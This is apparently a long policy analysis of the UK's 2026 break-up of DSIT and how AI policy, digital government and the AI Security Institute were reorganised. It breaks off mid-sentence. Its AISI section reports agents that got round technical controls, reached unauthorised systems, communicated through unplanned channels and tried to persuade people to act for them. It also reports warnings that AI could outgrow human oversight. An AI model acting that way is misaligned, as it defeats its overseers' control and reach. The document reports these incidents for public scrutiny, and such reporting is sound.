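On the first day, one peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", City AM reported. Both complaints are about time lost in the transition, and would no longer be convincing if the new structure eventually worked better than the old one.

The Institute for Government's usual figures for a new department total roughly £50 million, but Dunlop writes that reorganisations can cost "hundreds of millions of pounds". The cost depends heavily on IT and pay. Departments set their own pay scales for most staff, so when two teams with different salaries merge, the lower-paid team expects a rise, and the rise is permanent.

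DSIT's closure will probably cost much less than Dunlop's upper figure. Burnham enlarged two existing departments and rearranged the centre instead of building a complete new ministry, and some teams are returning to departments they left only in 2023. But staff from one organisation now have to fit into three, each with its own systems and rules.

The 2024 reorganisation gives a better idea of how long this might take. Starmer moved GDS and i.AI into DSIT that year, and Onwurah's committee later found that the change had caused "operational delays", according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. In July, Computer Weekly quoted Gilbert as saying that the people affected had finished their transition the same week the new government came in. By her account, a move involving three teams took two years.

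If the 2026 changes take as long, they will end in the summer of 2028, a year before the latest date for the next general election. They could go faster because the Cabinet Office and the culture department have handled parts of this work before, but the changes also involve many more people.

Early signs suggested a slow start. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that it was still uncertain on 21 July where GDS would go. The fact sheet settled this a day later. On 22 July the Commons business committee asked Reynolds for a full list of DBIST's policy areas, teams, budgets and joint ministers, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

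Two weeks after the announcement, ministers still had no published portfolios and DSIT's civil servants did not know where they would all end up, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Onwurah wrote to the three Secretaries of State on 3 August, asking for answers by 21 August. She received the joint letter on 8 September, seven weeks after the government announced the break-up.

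Some basic administration took longer still. DBIST had an interim permanent secretary in mid-September, when McDonald wrote to Onwurah. The Cabinet Office has kept a public list, *Government ministers and responsibilities*, since 2012, but did not update it for the new structure until 15 October.

The break-up does not explain all of this delay, because August is a quiet month in Whitehall and any new government needs time to share out jobs. AI policy work also continued. The government announced the Taskforce within four days of Burnham taking office, and Ollie Ilott was in charge of it by mid-August. Less prominent work probably suffered most, such as the consultation on digital replicas, which had no new unit or Cabinet-level minister to push it along.

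### Problems that could outlast the transition

Dunlop's strongest objection is about coordination, and it will still apply after all the staff have moved. DSIT could consider AI together with the data centres it runs on, related emerging technologies and the government's digital systems. Now AI strategy, infrastructure and GDS are in three different departments. Narayan has a post in two of them but not in DDCMS, which has GDS and i.AI. Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026) called DSIT's abolition "baffling" from the viewpoint of digital government.

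A commentator in Computer Weekly welcomed Narayan's place at Cabinet but wondered whether he had "a full picture" of his responsibilities and of whom he reported to. The writer thought Burnham had given up an existing department for coordination that did not yet exist between ministers with different incentives. Hallas had made a similar point in July about the three-way split.

The split would matter less if ministers had a regular place to settle technology questions together, but for a time they lost the one they had. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), Burnham cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees from twelve to seven in early September and abolished the committee on digital and technology. That committee had covered science, research and digital transformation across government, and none of the remaining ones had a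 specific brief for science or technology.

Burnham divided technology among three departments and, in the same summer, closed the committee where their ministers could have made binding decisions about it. The AI committee he announced on 30 November partly solves this problem. It could settle disputes over copyright or data centres if ministers bring them to it, but it will not obviously help with the rest of DSIT's old work, such as research funding or telecoms.

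Onwurah's warning about overloaded departments also concerns the long term, but it is harder to judge. Reynolds and Nandy each have more to do than their predecessors, and a Secretary of State can give serious attention to only a few things at once. McDonald, who has the science brief, is a minister in both DBIST and the health department. This could leave him too little time for research, or it could help get new research into the NHS, the sort of connection the government hoped for. Overload is easier to fix than a split between departments, since Burnham could appoint another minister without moving any teams.

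The change has also made Parliament's scrutiny of AI less direct. Commons select committees mostly mirror government departments, so Onwurah's committee lost its department when DSIT closed. In September MPs renamed it the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, which is small and supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Research Agenda notes that the same was true before DSIT existed.

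Byrne's committee now leads on DBIST, Dinenage's covers DDCMS, and the public administration committee covers the Cabinet Office. Onwurah can still hold hearings on AI and write to ministers, as she did throughout the autumn, but she no longer has a Secretary of State whose whole department answers to her committee. Byrne was already planning a hearing on trust and AI security when he wrote to Narayan. His committee must also examine trade, business and now all of science policy.

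Dunlop called the abolition a mistake but accepts that it is done, and urges Burnham to "demand more clarity of responsibilities". The joint letter provided some of that clarity. Naming a lead minister for copyright would take almost no effort and would not require another reorganisation, though bringing AI strategy, infrastructure and digital government back under one minister probably would.

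## Who runs AI in public services now?

Two organisations in different departments share responsibility for AI in public services. The AI Taskforce, at the centre of government, leads on getting the public sector to use AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which includes the Incubator for AI (i.AI), builds tools and writes technical rules. GDS is now part of the culture department (DDCMS).

The government left the boundary between the Cabinet Office and DDCMS vague. Under the July fact sheet, the Cabinet Office is responsible for public-sector AI adoption, but DDCMS continues to "drive the modernisation of government and public services via the GDS". These responsibilities overlap because it is hard to modernise a public service in 2026 without using AI. The overlap grew two days later. The press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* also gave the Taskforce the lead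 on "enabling transformation", which had been GDS's purpose for most of its existence. It does not mention GDS or i.AI.

GDS had a team called Public Sector AI Adoption, which is also the Taskforce's job. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Gould and Saanumi, 2026), written by two members of that team, reviewed ten months of a scheme that tries out AI in real public services. Six weeks after the review, responsibility for public-sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office.

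It is not clear whether the team moved too. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports that an internal document, which DSIT confirmed, assigned GDS, its product teams and its digital transformation group to DDCMS. MLex reported that ministers told MPs in September that they had not yet settled which departments would take a few policy areas and corporate functions, but expected to do so by the end of the month.

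### The units that came before

David Cameron's government set up GDS in the Cabinet Office in 2011 as a central team to build digital services and advise departments. Its best-known product is GOV.UK, which replaced hundreds of separate government websites. Richard Pope, the site's first product manager, described those years to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The team turned what it learned into a service standard, a set of rules for digital services that later applied across the public sector. It won influence mainly by showing departments working products. Relations with the Department for Work and Pensions were very difficult at first, but Pope thought they eventually produced probably the best digital delivery team in the public sector.

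Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister who had backed GDS, left the post in 2015. In 2019 a Commons committee found that digital government had lost momentum since his departure, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake-up in digital government*. The committee also found that political leadership was lacking and that GDS's role had become unclear and it had too little authority. *Organising for digital delivery*, a review written nine years after GDS began, was more positive, finding that government at its best could produce "world class digital services".

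The next two units divided the work further. In September 2020 Laura Gilbert joined Downing Street as its first director of data science. Her team, 10DS, gave the Prime Minister's office better information for its decisions. She says it replaced spreadsheets and the occasional photograph of a table with about 8,000 live data feeds. In 2021 the Cabinet Office created the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) to handle strategy, standards and skills, while GDS concentrated on building products, according to a government response published by UK Parliament. Departments continued to run their own programmes.

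Gilbert set up i.AI in late 2023, adding software engineers and cloud specialists to the expertise of 10DS. It was based in the Cabinet Office but reported to No.10. Applicants for engineering jobs had four hours to build a working app from a supplied dataset, and then had to explain their code. Gilbert's colleagues in policy had advised her to hire at least two "Whitehall sherpas", generalists who would translate for the technologists, for every technologist she hired, but she preferred to hire engineers who could explain themselves.

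Starmer's government then brought most of these teams together. DSIT took over supervision of GDS, CDDO and i.AI on 1 September 2024, and their budgets and formal accountability for spending followed later, according to evidence published by the House of Commons. In January 2025 Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the three had merged with the Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data, and with part of a unit on responsible technology. The enlarged body kept the GDS name. That June, Starmer also moved public-sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office into GDS.

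Gilbert told the committee that before the merger DSIT had about 2,200 people, of whom only 100 claimed some technical skill. She advised treating the digital centre as a somewhat separate enterprise within the department, because DSIT as a whole was unlikely to "change its species".

The last addition was a Government Chief AI Officer. Kalbir Sohi, the first holder, had been in post for six months when Trendall (2026) reported on him in June. Asked to describe the state of AI in the public sector in two words, Sohi chose "overwhelmed" as the first, because of the number of ideas and invitations he received every day. His post was in GDS, so unless it has moved, the Chief AI Officer works in DDCMS, where the AI minister has no role, and the Taskforce's director general works in the Cabinet Office.

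### What i.AI built

The best-known i.AI products belong to a set called Humphrey, named after the permanent secretary in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes three of them. One of these, Redbox, summarised policy papers, including the submissions in which officials ask ministers for decisions. Users could also upload their own documents, which Redbox searched for relevant passages before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. By early 2025 it had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and DSIT.

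Consult groups replies to public consultations by theme, a task that otherwise requires officials to read thousands of responses one by one. Parlex helps teams taking bills through Parliament plan for debates. Humphrey also included Minute, which transcribes meetings and drafts notes, and Lex, a tool for researching legislation.

Most of these tools help Whitehall policy officials with their ordinary work, partly because officials helped invent them. But i.AI has also built software for councils, including Extract, which turns old planning documents and maps into usable data. Councils are a harder market because there are hundreds of them, each with its own IT.

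i.AI's role may shrink as the AI companies' own products improve. A department that can buy a capable general assistant has less reason to ask a small government team to build one. Engineers would still have to connect the assistant to old government systems and check its work, but purchasing decisions would matter more.

### The levers over departments

Gilbert said that senior politicians were excited by what her teams could do and that many junior officials wanted to learn. But some people further down felt threatened when a central team, especially one with political backing, arrived to change how they worked.

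The table lists the main levers. "Probably" marks an inference from where the responsible team moved, because the government has not published a full list.

| Lever | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of large digital spending | GDS in DSIT, within Treasury rules | Probably GDS in DDCMS, within Treasury rules |
| Technical standards and AI guidance | GDS in DSIT | GDS in DDCMS |
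| Procurement | Government Commercial Agency in the Cabinet Office, with a specialist team in DSIT | The same agency; the specialist team is probably in DDCMS |
| Shared platforms | GDS in DSIT | GDS in DDCMS |
| Access to data | Each department, for the data it holds | No change |
| Budgets | Treasury | No change |

The Taskforce holds none of these itself. Procurement is the closest to it, because the purchasing agency belongs to the Cabinet Office.

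**Spending approval** was one of GDS's strongest powers in its early years. Departments needed permission from the centre for large digital and IT projects, so GDS could block a bad contract or a redundant website. This power is less useful for spreading AI, because the centre can block a project but cannot make a department propose one. In a letter of 14 July 2026, published by UK Parliament, Emran Mian, then DSIT's permanent secretary, wrote that it was "for departments to determine" their own digital objectives and investments.

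**Technical standards** can slow a project down, but they can also speed it up, because an official who can point to a central rule takes less personal risk in approving a new tool. *Guidance for AI adoption* describes a Government Digital Service (GDS) project to help public bodies develop, buy and use AI responsibly, including by being open with the public about it. An outside panel, chaired by Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, advises GDS on these standards. It first met in March 2026, according to GDS's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026).

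**Procurement** was split before Burnham arrived. The Government Commercial Agency opened on 1 April 2026, when the Cabinet Office merged several of its commercial teams with the Crown Commercial Service, according to the Government Commercial Function's strategy. One of the agency's routes for buying AI is a list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time. In May the list had 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

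DSIT had its own Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, which was planning a National Digital Exchange, an online marketplace for public-sector technology. In May the centre extended the exploratory phase from March to the summer, citing a restructuring, according to DSIT's *Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence*. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee had already questioned whether the centre could deliver the reforms expected of it. They blamed many failed digital programmes on the government's inability to act as an "intelligent customer", according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*.

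**Shared platforms** save departments from having to build their own systems. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs One Login, which gives more than 23 million users a single way to sign in to government services, and GOV.UK Pay, which takes payments. GDS could offer common AI tools in the same way, and this is probably its best way to reach bodies it cannot instruct.

**Data access** is still up to whoever holds the data. Each department is legally responsible for the personal information it collects, so it has to agree before a new tool can use that information. Government Transformation's *Monthly recap* lists data infrastructure among Narayan's responsibilities, but that does not entitle him to another department's records. The state of the data is often the larger problem. Pope told MPs about researchers who had examined individual databases in court and health systems to find out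 whether the data was fit for purpose.

**Treasury settlements** decide what departments can afford, which depends on the type of money as well as the amount. Public budgets separate capital, for one-off investment, from resource spending, which covers running costs such as salaries and software subscriptions. An AI service needs a lot of resource spending because it has to be maintained and paid for every month. MPs wanted resource spending to rise from between 43% and 46% of digital budgets to 75%, according to Beyond The Vote's summary, *Rewiring the state* (2026).

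The Treasury had given GDS more money. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, reported a £117.2 million increase in the plans for 2026–27. But the summary puts total public spending on digital technology at £26 billion a year, spread across departments that do not report it consistently. Any conditions the Treasury set on AI would apply to far more money than a central digital team controls.

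Mian also describes a softer form of pressure in his letter. GDS held half-yearly Digital Business Reviews with permanent secretaries, using common measures of performance. Mian, as head of the government's digital profession, chaired a committee of the departments' most senior digital officials. He wrote the letter six days before the new government began closing his department. The Cabinet Office did not mention his committee or name a new head of the profession in its fact sheet. If the reviews continue, the Taskforce will want them to cover AI adoption, but GDS designed the performance measures they use.

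### From prototype to several departments

Redbox started at a hackathon, where members of ministers' private offices suggested the idea and made a prototype with i.AI's engineers. The team later rolled it out.

The next such tool might read letters from the public, sort them by subject and draft replies for an official to check. Suppose the departments responsible for pensions, tax and immigration could all use it. The table shows how this imaginary tool would be handled under the old and new arrangements.

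| Step | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | GDS's AI adoption team, with departments | AI Taskforce, with departments |
| Build and test a prototype | i.AI, in GDS and DSIT | i.AI, in GDS and DDCMS |
| Set the standards it must meet | GDS in DSIT | GDS in DDCMS |
| Allow it to use real letters | Each of the three departments | Each of the three departments |
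| Buy the AI model and computing it needs | The buying body, often through the Government Commercial Agency | The same |
| Pay for wider use | Each department, from its Treasury settlement | The same |
| Introduce it to staff | Each department, with help from GDS | Each department, with the Taskforce leading on adoption and GDS on technical help |
| Check whether people use it | GDS, through its reviews | Unclear: the Taskforce leads on adoption, GDS designed the reviews |

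Several of the steps most likely to stop the tool have not changed. The pensions department still has to be willing to share letters containing medical details, and the tax authority still has to find money for running costs. The Taskforce is in a stronger position to argue with both than a GDS team in DSIT was.

It is now harder to get a tool from the people who choose it to the people who build it. Until July, the Technology Secretary was responsible for both groups. Now i.AI's engineers are in the department of Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary. If the Taskforce decided that the letters tool was urgent while the engineers were busy with something Nandy wanted first, Narayan would have to ask for their time.

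Suppose the prototype then makes mistakes with letters in Welsh. GDS might want three more months of testing, while the Taskforce, which ministers will judge on adoption, might want to start with English. Good teams often have this argument, and it usually improves the product, but between two departments it can lead to an exchange of ministerial letters that delays the tool.

Users can also have problems that the engineers need to hear about. For example, immigration caseworkers might stop using the tool because its drafts are too long. In the hackathon model, the engineers heard such complaints directly from users. If the Taskforce manages the relationship with departments and GDS manages the software, somebody has to pass the complaints from the Taskforce to GDS.

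### Where should digital government sit?

Most of the published argument is about GDS as a whole and began long before July. The case for the Cabinet Office rests on GDS's early years, when, Ball writes, it succeeded because the Cabinet Office's backing let it "strong-arm reluctant government departments". He calls the culture department "traditionally a minnow". Pope argued more generally, telling MPs that digital capacity is as fundamental to running a modern state as finance, and wondered whether GDS needed to become a counterpart to the Treasury.

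Dunlop, by contrast, doubts that moving AI to the Cabinet Office will necessarily speed up adoption, because GDS "struggled to implement digital transformation from the Cabinet Office".

Both are right about part of the period. GDS was strong in the Cabinet Office under Maude, and it was still there after 2015, under a different minister, when the Commons committee found it had lost authority. This suggests that sustained political backing did more for GDS than its location. Gilbert made a similar point about DSIT to MPs in 2025: "If it gets the right backing, it does not matter where it sits." But being close to the Prime Minister can make backing easier to get, and Maude would have had more trouble supporting GDS from a department with little influence over the others.

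The MPs who heard Gilbert's evidence later criticised the move to DSIT in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June. They found that the delays it caused, combined with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans. In passages quoted by Civil Service World, they also said Starmer should have put the digital centre in the Cabinet Office instead. However, they decided it would be "unrealistic" to recommend moving it back so late in the parliament.

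The committee instead asked for stronger leadership, with GDS left where it was. It wanted a Cabinet-level minister for digital transformation across government, an urgent review of GDS's remit and a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, according to Local Government Lawyer. The government's reply was due on 20 July, the day Burnham took office. He moved GDS again that week, exposing it to the disruption MPs had wanted to avoid. The committee had not suggested the department he chose and thought another location was best.

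The government's published reason for choosing DDCMS is thin. In the fact sheet, the Cabinet Office cites the "inseparable nature of culture and technology". That fairly describes streaming or social media, but GDS mostly works on things like sign-in systems, payments and benefit forms.

A better defence of putting GDS in DDCMS is that it will be a large part of the department's work, and Nandy may leave it alone to get on with the job, much as Gilbert recommended for DSIT. Keeping an operational body out of the Cabinet Office also fits Burnham's aim of a smaller centre. But GDS could be neglected. The department's new duties range from digital transformation to online harms, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball she expected plans for digital public services to "recede" while the department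 worked out how to introduce new online safety measures.

Other critics objected mainly to separating AI from the rest of digital government. Plunkett (2026), in *Don't scrap DSIT*, warned against this just before Burnham confirmed the break-up. He argued that devolution depends on good shared technology. Old outsourced IT systems hold councils back, he wrote, and leaving each council to build or buy its own technology is "about as empowering as handing out straitjackets". He wanted a refocused department to double the size of GDS Local, the team that works with councils, and to run more projects like i.AI's planning tools. He feared that an internal reorganisation would mean losing 18 months.

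That figure is a guess, and his point about councils is more important for the Taskforce. Whitehall can press its own departments to adopt AI, but it mostly has to persuade councils by offering something they want. GDS and i.AI make what Whitehall could offer, so outside central government the Taskforce may depend on them more than they depend on it.

### Links between the Taskforce and GDS

By early December 2026 the government had not published an agreement between the Taskforce and GDS, announced a joint board, or said who would decide if the two disagreed about a tool. They may well have private arrangements, since officials in both worked together at DSIT until the summer.

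Starmer's digital identity scheme was split in a similar way, with the Cabinet Office responsible for policy and legislation and GDS for the technical work. In evidence published by the House of Commons, a witness told MPs that this was "not unusual", because GDS builds services for many departments. Burnham cancelled the scheme before anyone could see whether the arrangement worked. The scheme was also an easier case, because it had one product and one department setting the requirements. AI adoption involves many tools, and people often discover what they need from a tool only after they start using it.

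The two sides do meet elsewhere. In his July letter, Mian described a regular forum, chaired by the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, where he discussed digital plans with other permanent secretaries. Romeo now also oversees the Taskforce, so she could use that forum to settle priorities with DDCMS's permanent secretary. Ministers could do the same in the AI committee that Burnham announced on 30 November, if Nandy is a member.

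Meanwhile, the centre of government has begun backing AI products. On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence published the announcement jointly, without DDCMS, although GDS may have given technical advice. If companies supply more of the government's AI through schemes like this one, the Taskforce will need i.AI less to build products, but it will still need GDS's standards and its help connecting new products to departments' existing systems.

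## What happened to the AI Security Institute?

Burnham moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. It kept its work, minister and legal status. But AISI, which investigates how the most advanced AI systems could do serious harm, now sits beside the AI Taskforce, whose purpose is to get the public sector using more AI.

### What AISI does

AISI is a research body, not a regulator. It studies "frontier" models, meaning the most capable at any given time, and developers often let its staff test a model before release. In a typical test, researchers set the model a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to defeat the safeguards that should stop the model from helping criminals. The developer can then fix the problems they find, and ministers get some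 warning of what upcoming models can do.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Institutes in several other countries now use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running such tests.

In tests published in May 2026, AISI found that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a finding Narayan reported to Parliament in September. At that rate it grows about twelvefold in 18 months, and most of the newest models were well ahead of the trend. In another study, AISI found that recent "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Nobody can recall an open model after its release,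 so this gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their operators' goals, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak set up in 2023 and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, around the time of the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, he turned it into a lasting body called the AI Safety Institute. Narayan describes it as the first of its kind in the world, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since created similar bodies.

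Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a statement published by UK Parliament, he said the new name better reflected the work the team had always done, and that this work did not include freedom of speech or deciding "what counts as bias". According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, AISI would focus on how AI could be used in chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. It would also gain a criminal misuse team and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

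In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It considered the models too vulnerable to cyber attack for that. Under its new name, AISI still had a remit beyond human criminals and hostile states. Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", and this part of the remit dominated the autumn of 2026.

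AISI has had at least three directors since the summer of 2025. Ollie Ilott left for a promotion in DSIT and now runs the AI Taskforce. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Nate Burnikell directs research, and Jade Leung is vice-chair.

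In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute has "over a hundred" technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it recruits them on lower salaries than private companies pay. Its current budget is unclear because the Prime Minister's Office has not said how much of the autumn Budget's £500 million for AI testing and security will go to AISI.

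### What the move changed

| | In DSIT | At the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Minister responsible | Narayan, as a junior minister | Narayan, attending Cabinet |
| Senior minister above him | Liz Kendall | Louise Haigh |
| Adoption teams alongside | GDS and i.AI | AI Taskforce |
| Legal form | Part of a department | Part of a department |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |

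Narayan had been AISI's minister since a reshuffle in September 2025, so the institute did not have to explain its work to a new minister. His promotion probably helped the institute more than the change of department did, because he can now raise its findings at Cabinet himself.

AISI already had direct access to Starmer when it was in DSIT, because Leung worked both at the institute and as the Prime Minister's adviser. She gave up both jobs only ten weeks after AISI moved in next to No.10, so the institute's directors now have to get Burnham's attention themselves.

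Ministers had also acted on AISI's findings under the old arrangement. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable of cyber attacks than anything it had tested before. The government then wrote an open letter to business leaders about the danger, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Showing that the move to the centre made AISI more influential would require evidence that it now achieves more than it did then.

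The reorganisation did not change the institute's legal position. AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence, so a Prime Minister can reorganise or close it as easily as Burnham closed DSIT. It also has no power to make a company hand over a model. When AISI published a letter to Burnham at the end of November, its website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT.

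The institute's lack of legal power mattered within weeks of the move. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same month, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access.

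A Prime Minister is better placed than a technology secretary to take up such a problem with Washington. It is unclear whether Burnham's involvement ended this one. But 17 days is a long time if a developer is about to release a model, and AISI had no legal means of shortening it.

### One minister for adoption and for warnings

Narayan is responsible for both the AI Taskforce and AISI. In his October speech he presented his Cabinet seat as a safety measure, saying Burnham had given it to him because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe.

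The rest of the case for the arrangement is analysis. A warning from a research body normally passes through several officials and a Secretary of State before it reaches the Prime Minister, and any of them can tone it down or set it aside. A warning from a body at the centre passes through fewer people. The Taskforce can also ask AISI about a model before recommending it to every department, and finding a flaw then is much less disruptive than finding it once thousands of civil servants depend on the model.

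The case against begins with Narayan's incentives, because Burnham will judge him partly on how much AI the public sector adopts. If AISI found a serious weakness in a tool that departments had just started using, its report would be a success for AISI but would embarrass Narayan's other team. AISI's staff are civil servants and cannot campaign against their own minister. Even without pressure from Narayan, a director hoping for a bigger budget might hold back unwelcome reports. This too is analysis, and there is no public evidence that it has happened.

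Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are outside experts, do not want AISI to lead the use of AI in the public sector, but they worry more about overstretching its technical staff than about a conflict of interest. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it has reasons to be polite about them whichever department it belongs to.

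The conflict inside government is also older than the Taskforce. Kendall was responsible for AISI while she promoted British AI companies and oversaw the teams that were putting AI into public services. Adoption is now one of the Prime Minister's own projects, with a unit next to his office and a chair who can phone him. If AISI issued a warning that conflicted with adoption, it would be challenging Burnham's programme as well as a department's.

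If proximity to Burnham helps, AISI's findings are likely to reach him quickly and change what he does, but if it compromises the institute, awkward findings are likely to be published late, softened or withheld. There were several chances in the autumn to check which was happening.

### The statement of 7 September

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond what their operators intended. House of Commons correspondence shows that Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan on 4 September what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. She also asked how confident he was in the safety tests developers run before release.

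Three days later, Narayan described the behaviour in general terms in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*. Agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they should not have had access to, communicated with one another through unplanned channels and sometimes tried to persuade people to act for them. All of this happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered.

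He acknowledged that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. He said that when the institute detected the incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It was now restricting internet access, monitoring tests in real time and strengthening the isolated environments where it runs models. A minister worried only about promoting AI might have preferred to omit this, although AISI had already published its findings and leaving it out would have looked worse.

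Narayan wrote in the statement that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, and that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their own countries. These points suggest that potential victims cannot protect themselves by following the rules, and that developers' precautions matter most. This is an argument for placing duties on developers, but Narayan did not propose any or say whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

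Most of the measures he listed concerned defence and recovery. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that can respond to incidents caused by AI agents. A further £210 million was for the cyber security of public services and £90 million for that of the wider economy. He would also consider whether existing cyber rules, including a forthcoming statutory code of practice, needed to cover autonomous AI more fully. AISI would supply evidence for that work.

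Three weeks later he put the same emphasis more plainly, telling Fortune that testing AI was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The exchanges over regulation

Britain has no general AI law. Before the move, ministers' policy was to regulate most AI "at the point of use", as Narayan told MPs in April (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For example, the medicines regulator would deal with an AI system that reads scans, and the financial regulator with one that approves loans. AISI's role was to gather evidence about the most advanced systems and inform government decisions. Regulating at the point of use works reasonably well for a product with one purpose, but it helps less when the danger lies in a general model that its developer has not yet released, because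 nobody is using it.

In March, ministers said they would legislate on AI where evidence of serious gaps showed a need. On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The wording was slightly more forceful, but the policy had hardly changed, despite the summer's incidents and the change of government.

Liam Byrne tried to find out more in letters he exchanged with Narayan (2026) in September and at a hearing of his committee on 13 October. The committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said officials on the last panel had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This is a critic's summary of the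 hearing, but it is consistent with Narayan's letter, which left every option open.

Byrne had also had trouble meeting the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a request from July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The delay spanned the summer break and the reorganisation, so AISI may not have been avoiding scrutiny. But it does show a drawback of the arrangement, which is that a body with a guaranteed route to the Prime Minister may feel less need to answer Parliament promptly. MPs are among the few people outside government who can ask whether ministers are ignoring the institute's advice.

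In his October speech Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that expert institutions matter as much as laws. The Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has many more experts but no such right, so it has to be invited in.

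### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. It was AISI's clearest public warning since the move. Self's *Burnham* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quote its main passages.

The directors wrote that developers were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up the work. This could lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people being involved. The directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

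The directors also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would work on much more capable systems. They stressed how unsure they were, but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control it if nothing changed.

The directors' last point was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of companies reaching recursive self-improvement, might appear only once either was already happening. This is a problem for the government's policy on legislation. Ministers had said they would act on evidence of serious gaps, and their own experts were now telling them that the most important evidence could arrive too late to be useful. The problem remains even though the directors were uncertain, because they were warning against waiting for certainty.

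The letter is encouraging but limited evidence of AISI's independence. It was blunt, and it came out a day after the directors sent it. However, Burnham himself had asked them to publish it, and it supported the message he wanted to give MPs that afternoon. The passages quoted in the press were about private companies' research and did not criticise the government's own use of AI. A warning about a tool that the Taskforce was already spreading through Whitehall would be stronger evidence, but no such warning had become public by early December.

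### Burnham's response

Burnham acted on the letter within a day, which is good evidence for the view that closeness helps. On 30 November he quoted it to the Liaison Committee and said the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He added that it was not "all doom". He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

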